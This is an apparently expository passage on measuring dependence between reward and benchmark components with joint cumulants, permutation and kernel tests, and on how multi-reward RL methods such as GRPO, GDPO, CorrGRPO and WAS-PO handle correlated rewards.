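A training group of eight responses to one prompt gives almost no information about third-order cumulants. An estimate of k(X, X, Y) would have to exceed 1.2 to be significant. Even when X is standard normal and Y is X² rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so that X determines Y completely, the true joint cumulant is only 1.41.

The analyst can instead calculate the joint k-statistic separately for each prompt and average the results. With eight responses per prompt, a value of 0.1 reaches the 5% threshold at about 150 prompts, or 1,200 responses. The estimates need to be unbiased, because the plain third-order estimate, which averages abc, comes to only 66% of the true value in groups of eight, and averaging over more prompts does not correct it. The result describes the average dependence within prompts, so opposite dependences on different prompts can still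 cancel.

On a leaderboard of 40 models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.31 to be significant, and a standardized k(X, X, Y) at least about 0.46. Models from the same developer often resemble each other, so 40 models may give only as much information as a much smaller number of unrelated ones. An analyst can realistically test additivity only for the variance of a leaderboard's total, and will detect only fairly strong dependence.

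### The permutation test

The standard errors in the table assume normal components, but most component scores are not normal. A permutation test avoids this assumption. The analyst leaves X in place, shuffles the values of Y across the cases, and recalculates the gap. Shuffling keeps the distribution of each component but breaks any connection between them. After 999 shuffles, the analyst counts the shuffled gaps that are at least as far from zero as the observed gap, adds one, and divides by 1,000 to get the p-value.

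Ten programs are few enough to list every outcome. Eight programs compile and four pass the tests, and there are 210 ways to assign the four passes to the ten programs. In 70 of these, all four passes go to programs that compile, as in the data, and the covariance is 0.08. In 28, both programs that do not compile pass, and the covariance is −0.12. In the other 112, one of them passes, and the covariance is −0.02. The p-value is (70 + 28)/210, or about 0.47. The two points are dependent, because a program cannot pass without compiling, but ten programs are too few for the test to detect this. With 40 programs in the same proportions, the p-value is about 0.013.

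With more than two components, the analyst keeps one in place and shuffles each of the others separately. To test whether one component is independent of all the others together, the analyst shuffles only that one.

When prompts differ in difficulty, the analyst also has to decide whether to shuffle across prompts or within them. In the earlier example, correctness and brevity are independent within the MATH and AIME benchmarks but have a covariance of 0.057 when the benchmarks are pooled. Shuffling across the pooled attempts tests for independence in the pooled population, and with enough attempts the test will reject independence. Shuffling within each benchmark preserves the difference in difficulty, so the shuffled covariances average 0.057 instead of zero. The test then checks whether correctness and brevity depend on each other beyond what difficulty explains. For a training algorithm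 that compares responses to the same prompt, the analyst should shuffle within each prompt.

### Clusters

Ordinary shuffling assumes that the cases are independent of each other. Suppose there are 100 prompts with eight responses each, and both components depend only on the prompt, so all eight responses receive the same scores. If the components are independent and standard normal across prompts, their estimated covariance has a standard error of 0.1. Shuffling all 800 responses individually would give a standard error of only 0.035, and a test at the 5% level would wrongly reject independence about 49% of the time. The analyst can avoid this by keeping each prompt's eight values of Y together and shuffling these blocks across prompts.

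A confidence interval for the gap should also account for clustering. The analyst samples with replacement from whole clusters, such as all the responses to a prompt or all the models from a developer, and recalculates the gap. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms an approximate 95% confidence interval. This works poorly with few clusters. For example, a leaderboard with 40 models from six developers has only six clusters to resample.

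### Outliers and multiple tests

A single case can dominate the higher orders. Suppose a recording error gives one of 500 cases a score of 10 on each of two independent standard normal components, X and Y. The error adds about 0.2 to the covariance (4.5 standard errors), about 2 to k(X, X, Y) (31 standard errors), and almost 20 to k(X, X, Y, Y) (more than 200 standard errors). A permutation test offers little protection, because only one shuffle in 500 puts the two extreme values back in the same case.

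The analyst should inspect the most extreme cases and report the gaps with and without them. If the scores are genuinely heavy-tailed, removing the extremes removes part of what the analyst is trying to measure. Repeating the test on ranks instead of scores also limits the influence of any one case. This can reveal dependence, but gaps computed from ranks do not describe the original total.

A reward with five components has 105 joint cumulants of orders 2 to 4 that involve at least two components. If the components were independent and the analyst tested each joint cumulant at the 5% level, about five would appear significant by chance. Sejdinovic, Gretton and Bergsma (2013), in *A Kernel Test for Three-Variable Interactions*, raise the same concern about statistical models that test each interaction separately.

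Dividing the 5% level by 105 solves the problem but raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard errors, so detecting the same dependence with 80% probability takes about 2.4 times as many cases. Alternatively, the analyst can divide each joint k-statistic by its standard error, record the largest absolute value in each shuffle, and compare the largest absolute value in the original data with the distribution of these maxima. This accounts for any correlation among the 105 estimates. The same method works if the analyst tries many sets of weights and reports the largest gap, provided the search is repeated in every shuffle.

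### What a non-significant gap establishes

A gap may be non-significant only because the sample is too small, as with the ten programs. To show that a gap is small, the analyst has to choose a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside it. A 90% interval is usual because it corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

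Suppose two standard normal components have an estimated order-2 gap of 0.03 in 500 cases. Their total would have a variance of 2 if they were independent, and the analyst has decided that a gap smaller than 10% of this, or 0.2, does not matter. The standard error is 0.09, so the interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.18. Since this is within the margin, the analyst can report that the gap is less than 10% of the variance. Suppose the same sample has an estimated order-3 gap of 0.1, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.54. This gap is not significant either, but a gap of 0.54 would give the total a skewness of about 0.19, so the analyst cannot conclude that the total has the same shape as under independence.

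Showing that the gap is small takes more cases than finding that it is not significant. If the true gap of order 2 is zero, the analyst needs about 860 cases for an 80% chance that the interval will fit within the margin of 0.2. Even a narrow interval around zero limits the gap only at one order and for one set of weights. To check for dependence that cancels in the total, as with the two ratings from 1 to 3, the analyst needs intervals for the separate joint cumulants.

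### Kernel tests

Other tests check for any dependence between components, including dependence that doesn't affect the cumulants of a total. A common one is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). The analyst uses a kernel to measure how similar each pair of cases is in X and in Y, which gives two n-by-n tables. The analyst subtracts the row and column averages from each table and adds back its overall average, then multiplies matching entries of the two tables and averages the products. The result is large if cases with similar values of X also tend to have similar values of Y. Shuffling one component's values across cases and recomputing the result shows how large it would be by chance.

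If the kernel is the product of two values, HSIC is the square of the plain covariance estimate and misses the same dependences that covariance does. With a suitable kernel, such as exp(−(x − x′)²/(2σ²)), the population HSIC is zero only if the components are independent. For the two ratings, a kernel that equals 1 for identical ratings and 0 otherwise is enough. The population HSIC is then the sum of the squared differences between the joint probabilities and the products of the marginal probabilities. Six of the nine cells differ by 1/18, so HSIC is 6/324, or about 0.019, even though every gap at equal weights is zero.

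This generality reduces the test's power against specific alternatives. For the ratings, the test is equivalent to the chi-squared test on the nine cells, and it needs about 70 cases to detect the dependence with 80% probability. An analyst who knew to test only the third cumulant of X − Y would need about 50.

Bonnier and colleagues developed a family of kernelized cumulants that are all zero if and only if the variables are independent. HSIC is the lowest-order member. They compared it with the next order, which corresponds to k(X, X, Y) and which they call the cross-skewness independence criterion. In one experiment, X was uniform between 0 and 1, and Y was a one-to-one function of X half the time and independent noise otherwise. They tested whether X and Y² were independent. The third-order test detected the dependence more often than HSIC at every sample size from 6 to 60. It also did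 better on traffic data from São Paulo, except in the smallest samples, where the two were similar. However, Bonnier and colleagues chose the best value of σ separately for each method and sample size. An analyst with one data set would need a further correction for multiple testing to do this, so the reported detection rates are probably optimistic.

Kernel tests also extend to three components. For the two votes and their agreement, HSIC is zero for every pair, even though the three are jointly dependent. Sejdinovic and colleagues propose an interaction statistic that detects this dependence by multiplying three centered tables instead of two. When the kernel is the product of two values, this statistic is the square of the plain estimate of κ(X, Y, Z).

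Kernel tests, unlike the gaps, don't measure how dependence changes the total. An order-2 gap of 0.16 in a variance of 0.56 means that 0.16 of the variance comes from the components varying together. An HSIC of 0.019 can't be interpreted this way, and its value depends on the kernel. The kernel tables also grow with the square of the number of cases, so 10,000 cases require 100 million entries per component. A kernel test is still worth adding to check whether the components are dependent at all.

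### Cumulants from network weights

If a neural network computes the score, we may be able to estimate cumulants from its weights without running it on any cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that assumes normally distributed inputs and approximates the cumulants layer by layer. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the joint cumulants in a way that can be calculated exactly, by the same linearity that gives the gap formula, but each nonlinear step requires an approximation. For randomly initialized networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions had about a tenth to a hundredth of the mean squared error of sampling for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to order 4 did worse than sampling.

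The method does not yet work for trained reward models. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that the method does not track specific higher-order cumulants that training can make important. The method also requires a mathematical description of the inputs, which real prompts do not have. Depth is an obstacle even without training. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of ARC's follow-up contest on random 32-layer networks, concluded that methods of this kind were not competitive there.

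## Rewards that add several components

Developers who train a language model on several rewards usually record every component for every response, so they can run the cumulant check directly. Dependence between the components also affects training, because the common algorithms divide rewards by standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a total depends on how its components vary together.

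### Adding before or after rescaling

Let R = w1·R1 + … + wk·Rk be the weighted total for a response. GRPO gives the response the advantage

A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group of responses to the same prompt. Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones.

GDPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, rescales each component before adding:

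A = w1·(R1 − mean(R1))/std(R1) + … + wk·(Rk − mean(Rk))/std(Rk).

It then normalizes these sums across the whole training batch. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses this method to train a search agent.

Liu and colleagues introduced the change because GRPO can give the same advantages to responses that earned different rewards. Suppose a group has two responses scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first response earns nothing. GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second response earns one point or both. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, before the batch step. Covariance is part of the reason. When the second response earns both points, each component has a sample variance of 0.5 and their covariance is also 0.5. The total therefore has a variance of 2, and the additivity gap accounts for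 half of it. Without the gap, GRPO's advantages would be ±1.

Rescaling each component can magnify small differences, as He, Bi and colleagues (2026) show in *SAW* with a group of four responses. The model has almost mastered one reward, so its scores differ from their mean by at most 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these differences into ±1.41, almost as large as the 1.73 for a real success on the other reward. *SAW* instead weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward counts for less once the responses all earn nearly the same. This raised accuracy on a function-calling benchmark by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the baseline was GRPO or GDPO.

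### The gap in GRPO's divisor

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. The square of this divisor is the total's variance, which equals the sum of the components' variances plus the order-2 gap. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this identity. The compile-and-test reward, with pass rates of 0.8 and 0.4, illustrates the identity's effect.

| | Actual total | If cumulants added |
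|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Third cumulant | −0.144 | −0.048 |
| Advantage of code that does not compile | −1.60 | −1.90 |
| Advantage of code that only compiles | −0.27 | −0.32 |
| Advantage of code that passes | 1.07 | 1.26 |

The covariance makes every advantage about 15% smaller. All responses in the group share the divisor, so their ranking does not change, but the prompt's influence relative to other prompts in the batch does. Dividing by the standard deviation also does not change the skewness, which is −0.34 for this total, compared with −0.19 for a total of independent points with the same pass rates.

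For any two pass-or-fail rewards where the second requires the first, the gaps depend only on the pass rates p and q:

covariance = q(1 − p)
gap of order 2 = 2q(1 − p)
gap of order 3 = 6q(1 − p)(1 − p − q).

The last formula uses X² = X for a 0-or-1 score, which gives (X − p)² = (1 − 2p)X + p². The joint cumulant κ(2,1) is therefore (1 − 2p) times the covariance, and κ(1,2) is (1 − 2q) times the covariance. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, the gaps are 0.16 and −0.096, as before. The formulas for κ(2,1) and κ(1,2) do not require nesting, so for any pair of pass-or-fail rewards, the third cumulant contains no information about dependence beyond the covariance and the two pass rates.

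The correlation of the nested pair is the square root of q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)), which rises with q if p stays fixed. Hu and colleagues report a training run that rewarded programs for running without errors and for passing all their tests. After about 100 steps, the share of programs that ran (p) stayed between 0.92 and 0.96, while the share that passed (q) rose from about 0.36 to 0.54. If every prompt had those rates, with p at 0.94, the correlation would rise from 0.19 to 0.27. The dependence between two rewards can therefore change during training even if the code that computes them stays the same.

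### CorrGRPO

Hu and colleagues object to GRPO's divisor because large-scale rewards dominate it. In their example, each of four responses receives three rewards. The first two rewards have a correlation of 0.976 with each other and 0.110 with the third. The third reward has a variance of 14.17, and the total has a variance of 15.55, so the third reward supplies 91% of the variance in the divisor. If the first two rewards were uncorrelated, the divisor would be only about 1% smaller.

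CorrGRPO keeps the numerator, R − mean(R), but its divisor is the square root of the sum of all entries in the rewards' correlation matrix instead of their covariance matrix. In the example, this is √(3 + 2 × (0.976 + 0.110 + 0.110)) = 2.32, compared with 3.94 for GRPO. The third reward still dominates the numerator, so it largely determines which responses have positive advantages. Hu and colleagues show that, for a single prompt, the two methods' reward gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length.

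CorrGRPO's divisor is computed from correlations, which have no units, so multiplying every reward by ten makes its advantages ten times as large, while GRPO's stay the same. With only one reward, the divisor is 1, and CorrGRPO just subtracts the mean. CorrGRPO therefore makes two changes to GRPO. It responds to correlation on a common scale, and it no longer divides by the spread of the total reward. Liu and colleagues had tried the second change alone on a tool-calling task, and the format reward failed to converge.

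In the coding experiments, Hu and colleagues combined seven rewards. Four form a chain in which each step requires the previous one: valid syntax (weight 0.05), compiling (0.05), running without errors (0.25) and passing every test (0.60). A reward for speed (0.20) also requires passing every test. The other two are for the response format (0.05) and structural similarity to a reference solution (0.30). The table gives how many of the 228 problems in a LeetCode test set were solved, followed by the average score on that set and three other coding benchmarks.

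| Model size (parameters) | Solved: GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO | Average: GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 7 | 8 | 9 | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 15 | 16 | 20 | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 28 | 25 | 33 | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 36 | 37 | 55 | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

A score of 15% on 228 problems has a standard error of about five problems, so only the largest model's gain on the LeetCode set is clearly more than noise. The change went in the same direction at every model size, which is additional evidence that the method helps. CorrGRPO also did better than GRPO when an agent had two rewards that could conflict, one point for completing the user's task and another for not carrying out malicious instructions hidden in its tools' output. On InjecAgent, a separate test of such attacks, the success rate was 5.5%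 to 8.0% after CorrGRPO training and 8.8% to 13.9% after GRPO training.

These comparisons do not show which of CorrGRPO's two changes produced the gains. Hu and colleagues also tried the correlation divisor in the final batch step of GDPO, where it scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor. The LeetCode score rose from 16.23% to 17.11%, but the average over the four benchmarks fell from 48.88% to 48.21%. This suggests much of CorrGRPO's benefit comes from changing the relative influence of different prompts.

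### Removing the correlation before adding

Another approach is to whiten the rewards, which means making them uncorrelated, before applying the weights. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) applies whitening within each type of task, because a mathematics problem and a chat prompt have different sets of rewards. In its examples, correctness in mathematics or code can correlate with length, and a reward model's score can correlate with both length and rubric scores.

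Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, measured how much correlation contributes to the variance of a summed reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure weighted 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After each reward is rescaled to a variance of 1, the variance of each weighted component is its squared weight. The order-2 gap is the total variance minus the sum of these squared weights. With accuracy and format alone, the average correlation was 0.645, so the gap is 2 × 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.645 = 0.645, or 34% of the total variance of 1.895.

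| Rewards | Sum of variances | Gap | Gap as share of total | Training reward, WAS-PO vs GDPO | Held-out accuracy, WAS-PO vs GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, format | 1.25 | 0.65 | 34% | −1.5% | −0.017 |
| Accuracy, format, length | 1.34 | 1.27 | 49% | +3.8% | −0.008 |
| All four | 1.38 | 1.80 | 57% | +3.9% | −0.030 |

The correlations used to calculate these shares come from whole batches of 32 responses to eight prompts. They partly reflect differences in difficulty between prompts, so they are not the correlations within a GRPO group.

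The method, WAS-PO, rescales each reward across the batch, whitens the results and then applies the weights. For two rewards with weights a ≥ b > 0 and correlation ρ, whitening replaces the weights with

The expression is (a + b)/(2√(1 + ρ)) + (a − b)/(2√(1 − ρ)) for the heavier reward and (a + b)/(2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b)/(2√(1 − ρ)) for the lighter one.

The first term in each line comes from the sum of the two rewards and the second from their difference. When the rewards are highly correlated, their difference is small, and whitening magnifies it. The lighter reward enters this difference with a minus sign. Its weight becomes negative when

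ρ > 2ab/(a² + b²),

and training then favors responses that score lower on that reward, if the other reward is the same. With weights of 1.0 and 0.5 the threshold is 0.80, and with 1.0 and 0.3 it is 0.55. The compile-and-test rewards have a correlation of 0.41, so if passing has a weight of 1 after rescaling, whitening would reverse the compile reward at any weight below about 0.21.

Olaleye and colleagues saw such a reversal when they trained the model on grade-school mathematics. The accuracy reward had weight 1.0, and the format reward, which the model could receive only for a correct answer, had weight 0.3. At step 10, the correlation between the two rewards was about 0.98, which gives whitened weights of 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for format. Between steps 10 and 500, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, while accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.81. The model could abandon the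 format without losing accuracy, because the grader accepted the last number in a response if it found no formatted answer. The actual correlation had dropped to about 0.41 by step 50, but WAS-PO uses a slowly updated moving average of the correlation, so the format weight stayed negative. Under GDPO, both rewards rose to 0.86. Olaleye and colleagues warn that a safety reward could be reversed in the same way.

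The tool-calling results also only weakly support whitening. With three or four rewards, WAS-PO reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, but its held-out accuracy was no better. The held-out difference with three rewards was not significant, and the difference with four comes from two runs per method. WAS-PO also rescales rewards across the batch instead of within each prompt. Olaleye and colleagues tested that change separately only with two rewards, so they cannot attribute the training gains to whitening.

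### What the weights apply to

Whether to correct for correlation depends on what the designer means by a weight. If a weight is the value of one point of the raw reward, the aim is to maximize w1·E[R1] + … + wk·E[Rk]. The mean of a sum equals the sum of the means even when the components are correlated, so no correction is needed. For example, a program that compiles and passes its tests is worth the value of the compile point plus the value of the test point, however often the two occur together.

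A weight can instead apply to the distinct content of each reward. Olaleye and colleagues adopt this reading for WAS-PO. For example, a designer who gives length a weight of 0.3 may not want length to count for more just because long responses also tend to be accurate. On this reading, adding correlated rewards counts their shared variation more than once, and whitening corrects for this. CorrGRPO is closer to the first reading because it leaves the designer's weights in the numerator and uses correlation only to set the size of the update.

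Even on the first reading, GRPO can give the same raw reward difference different weight on different prompts. Suppose the compile and test points have the same variances on two prompts but are independent on one and nested on the other. A response one point above its prompt's mean has an 18% larger advantage on the first prompt, because positive covariance on the second increases the standard deviation GRPO divides by. A designer who wants raw rewards to count equally on every prompt would subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

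The first reading is the safer default. Whitening requires estimating correlations that change during training, and it can reverse a reward the designer wanted to increase. If two rewards measure almost the same thing, a designer can merge them or lower one weight directly. Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging near-duplicates and do not recommend WAS-PO for improving held-out accuracy.

Designers sometimes create dependence on purpose. Liu and colleagues found that training may increase an easy reward at the expense of a harder one, even when the harder one has a larger weight. They therefore give the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold. Suppose 60% of responses are correct and half are short, independently. If each property earns one point separately, the points have variances of 0.24 and 0.25, and the total has a variance of 0.49. If only correct responses can earn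 the point for being short, 30% earn it. The two variances then sum to 0.45, but the total has a variance of 0.69. The gap of 0.24 comes from the intended rule, so removing it would partly undo the designer's decision.

### Where correlations come from

The nested and conditional rewards above are dependent by construction. A developer can see the dependence in the code, and it remains in any population where both rewards vary. Most of WAS-PO's tool-calling rewards are of this kind, because a response with zero accuracy earned nothing for format, length or structure.

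Other rewards have components that are dependent because they share a cause, such as response length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that participants perceived longer responses as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, with a coefficient of 0.09 for each. If these coefficients are on a standardized scale, length alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.008 between the two ratings. Several shared causes together can produce a larger correlation. A developer can check how much length contributes by shuffling the component scores only among responses of similar length.

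Dependence can also arise because one model produces all the scores. A multi-attribute reward model converts a response into a list of internal features, and each of its heads computes a score as a weighted sum of those features. Suppose two features are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The scores from a helpfulness head with weights 0.8 and 0.6 and a correctness head with weights 0.6 and 0.8 then have a correlation of 0.96, even if helpfulness and correctness themselves vary independently. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses heads of this form and assumes that the attribute scores together have a positive covariance with the score from a separate head for overall preference.

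Published measurements of the correlation between heads' outputs are scarce. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) reports a related figure, the correlation between attributes' weights on a common list of reward heads. The weights for storytelling have a correlation of about 0.87 with those for humor and with those for linguistic creativity, so the three sets of weights combine the heads in similar ways. This figure does not measure the correlation between the attributes' scores across responses.

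For evaluation scores, *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) reports rank correlations among four ratings of 11,892 responses.

| | Completeness | Practicality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Practicality | | | 0.63 |

If a developer converted each rating to ranks, rescaled the ranks to a variance of 1 and added them with equal weights, the total would have a variance of 7.70. The gap would be 3.70, or 48% of that variance. Most of the gap would come from practicality, which correlates with both completeness and safety, and little would come from correctness. The responses come from six models in two languages, so differences between models and languages may account for some of the correlation.

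### Making a reward independent of length

Some researchers try to train a reward model so that its reward is independent of certain features, usually ones that should not affect it, such as length or flattery. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sort responses into bins by length and penalize differences between the bins' reward distributions. Their penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between two bins in the average of a function of the reward, taken over a broad class of functions. With a suitable class, it is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it can detect differences in spread and skewness as well as in the mean.

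They aim for a stronger property, counterfactual invariance, which means that the reward would not change if a response's length changed and everything about the response that length does not affect stayed the same. Wang and colleagues note that independence is necessary for this but not sufficient. For example, suppose a reward is +1 for long answers to technical questions and short answers to simple ones, and −1 otherwise. If half the questions are technical and length is unrelated to the type of question, the reward is independent of length, but changing the length of any answer changes its reward. The two votes and their agreement have the same structure.

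Enforcing independence can also remove useful information. If better answers tend to be longer because they contain more relevant detail, an accurate reward will not be independent of length. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that applies the penalty separately to the responses people chose and the ones they rejected. It allows chosen responses to be longer and score higher than rejected ones, but penalizes a reward that varies with length within either set.

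*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses mutual information, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. It criticizes earlier methods for handling only one bias or only linear correlation. Two other papers try to separate the unwanted features inside the model. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes the intention behind a prompt from response features that do not depend on the prompt. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* divides the model's internal representation into factors that suffice to predict the reward and factors, such as length, that are irrelevant to it.

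### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

A reward model can also give a response a high score regardless of the prompt. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in score between chosen and rejected responses, then replaced the original prompt with others from the data set. For one widely used type of reward model, the differences stayed centered near their original values, so they depended mostly on the responses.

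Mao and colleagues write the reward as r(x, y) = r1(x, y) + r2(y), where x is the prompt and y the response. The second term is the prompt-free reward. As with any total, many splits are possible, so they add a requirement. For a given pair of responses, let Δ be the difference in reward under a prompt and d the prompt-free part of that difference. They choose d so that

the average over prompts of 1/(1 + exp(−(Δ − d))) is 1/2.

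The expression inside the average is the probability that the reward model would prefer the first response once d is subtracted. The remaining, prompt-related reward therefore favors neither response on average. The average falls as d rises, so d can be found by bisection.

Mao and colleagues define the independence of the two parts in terms of the preferences that the rewards imply, not the rewards themselves, so the parts can still fail the cumulant check. Suppose Δ is 0, 0 and 6 under three equally likely prompts. The solution is d = 1.08, which leaves prompt-related differences of −1.08, −1.08 and 4.92, with a mean of 0.92. Swapping the two responses reverses every sign. If both orders are equally common, the parts have a covariance of 1.08 × 0.92, or about 0.99. Their variances sum to about 10, but the variance of Δ is 12.

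Using the ordinary average of Δ for d would remove this gap. In the example, d would be 2 or −2, and the parts would have variances of 4 and 8, which sum to 12. Mao and colleagues reject that choice because they think it does not properly represent the model's preference between the responses alone. The ordinary average also ensures only zero covariance, not independence. If some pairs of responses are more sensitive to the prompt than others, the parts are still dependent, which can produce a gap in higher-order cumulants.

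During training, their method first updates the reward model on pairs with small prompt-free differences and returns the others to the pool for later. They report that this improved the reward model's accuracy on new data and the language models trained with it. These gains support using the split to select training data, which does not require the two parts to be statistically independent.

### Beyond correlation

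GRPO, GDPO, SAW, CorrGRPO and WAS-PO combine rewards using only means, variances and correlations. Higher cumulants appear in research on single rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses cumulants up to the fourth to describe uncertainty about the reward of one response. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies cumulants to the distribution of a total reward in training that penalizes departure from the original model. It suggests that the third and fourth cumulants reflect skewness and tails typical of rewards with several objectives. Neither analysis uses joint cumulants to test whether the components of a reward are independent.

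For two pass-or-fail rewards, this omission does not matter, because zero covariance implies independence. It can matter with three, as when a reward adds the two graders' votes from the earlier example and their agreement. All three pairwise correlations are zero, so whitening changes nothing, and GRPO's divisor is the same as for independent terms. But in a large group, a quarter of the responses would have an advantage of 1.73, twice as many as with independent terms, and the rest would have −0.58. A developer could detect the difference by logging the third-order joint cumulant of the components, averaged over many prompts.

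## Benchmark totals and the ability that items share

The same benchmark can pass the cumulant check in one population of models and fail it in another. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and half the models are strong. Strong models pass each item with probability 0.9, and weak models with probability 0.3. For any given model, results on different items are independent.

| Population | Sum of item variances | Variance of the total | Gap of order 2 |
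|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one strong model | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Repeated runs of one weak model | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| One run of each of many models | 24 | 915 | 891 |

Over repeated runs of a strong model, each item has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the variances add. Across models, each item has a pass rate of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24, so the item variances sum to 24. The variance of the total is much larger than 24 because strong models pass about 90 items and weak ones about 30. Items are dependent across models because passing one is evidence that the model is strong, which raises the chance of passing any other from 60% to 75%.

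### The law of total cumulance

Let M be the model, and write κ(X, Y | M) for the covariance of two item scores over repeated runs of that model and E[X | M] for the mean of X over those runs. The covariance across models is then

κ(X, Y) = E[κ(X, Y | M)] + κ(E[X | M], E[Y | M]).

The first term is the average covariance within models, and the second is the covariance across models between the two items' pass rates. In the example, the first term is zero. Each model's pass rate is either 0.3 above the mean on both items or 0.3 below it on both, so the second term is 0.3² = 0.09. The 100 items form 9,900 ordered pairs, so their covariances sum to 9,900 × 0.09 = 891.

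This is the simplest case of the law of total cumulance, which Pitters (2017), in *On the number of segregating sites*, a paper on genetic variation, credits to David Brillinger. For n variables, the law sums over all partitions of the list. Each partition contributes the joint cumulant, across models, of its blocks' conditional joint cumulants. For three variables, the five partitions give

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[κ(X, Y, Z | M)]
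+ κ(E[X | M], κ(Y, Z | M)) + κ(E[Y | M], κ(X, Z | M)) + κ(E[Z | M], κ(X, Y | M))
+ κ(E[X | M], E[Y | M], E[Z | M]).

Partitions appear because cumulants are taken twice, first within each model and then across models. For a single model M, E[exp(t1X1 + … + tnXn) | M] equals exp(K_M(t)), where the coefficients of K_M(t) are the model's joint cumulants. Averaging over models and taking the logarithm gives log E[exp(K_M(t))]. This is also the logarithm of the mean of an exponential, so its series contains the joint cumulants of the terms of K_M. Each way of building the product t1t2…tn from those terms partitions the variables into blocks.

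Putting the benchmark total S in all three places gives

κ3(S) = E[κ3(S | M)] + 3κ(E[S | M], Var(S | M)) + κ3(E[S | M]).

In the example, these terms are 0.6, −540 and 0. The middle term is negative because strong models have higher means and smaller variances. The items' third cumulants sum to −4.8, so the gap of order 3 is −534.6. This gap is small relative to the total's spread, since the total's variance is 915 and its skewness is only −0.02.

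### Conditional independence and item response theory

Item scores are conditionally independent given M if they are independent for every value of M. Any conditional joint cumulant of two or more different items is then zero. For n different items, the only partition left is the one with every item in its own block, so

κ(X1, …, Xn) = κ(p1(M), …, pn(M)),

where pi(M) is the model's probability of passing item i. All the dependence between different items comes from the way their pass probabilities vary together across models.

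Item response theory, which comes from the statistics of educational tests, describes these probabilities with a few numbers. In its two-parameter version, a model with ability θ passes an item with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model passes an item half the time, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the probability of passing rises with ability. If every item in the example has a = 1 and b = 0, the strong models have an ability of 2.20 and the weak ones −0.85. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) fitted an equivalent formula to the results of 2,211 models on six benchmarks, the largest of which has 12,032 items.

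The theory assumes that items are conditionally independent given θ (local independence). This is a stronger assumption than conditional independence given the model. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected 20 responses from each model to each item and treated them as independent for a given model and item. That assumption is plausible when each response comes from fresh random sampling, but it does not imply local independence. Suppose two types of model have the same θ. One passes mathematics items with probability 0.8 and history items with probability 0.4, while the other does the reverse. If models with this θ are split equally between the two types, any two mathematics items have a covariance of 0.04, and a mathematics item and a history item have a covariance of −0.04.

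In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested local independence on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face ran this leaderboard until March 2025, scoring openly available models on six benchmarks. They repeatedly sampled items and compared six statistical structures, ranging from a single ability to a separate ability for each benchmark. They preferred a structure with one general ability shared by all items and an additional ability specific to each benchmark. Some pairs of items remained associated even under this structure, so local independence failed.

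### Why a large gap can be desirable

A benchmark can rank models only if its items are dependent. If the 100 items were independent across models, a model's score on half of them would not predict its score on the other half, so the total would poorly predict performance on new items of the same kind. A large gap of order 2 means that the same models tend to do well across the items.

Coefficient alpha, a standard measure of a test's reliability, is a rescaled version of this gap. For k items,

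alpha = k/(k − 1) × (gap of order 2) / Var(S).

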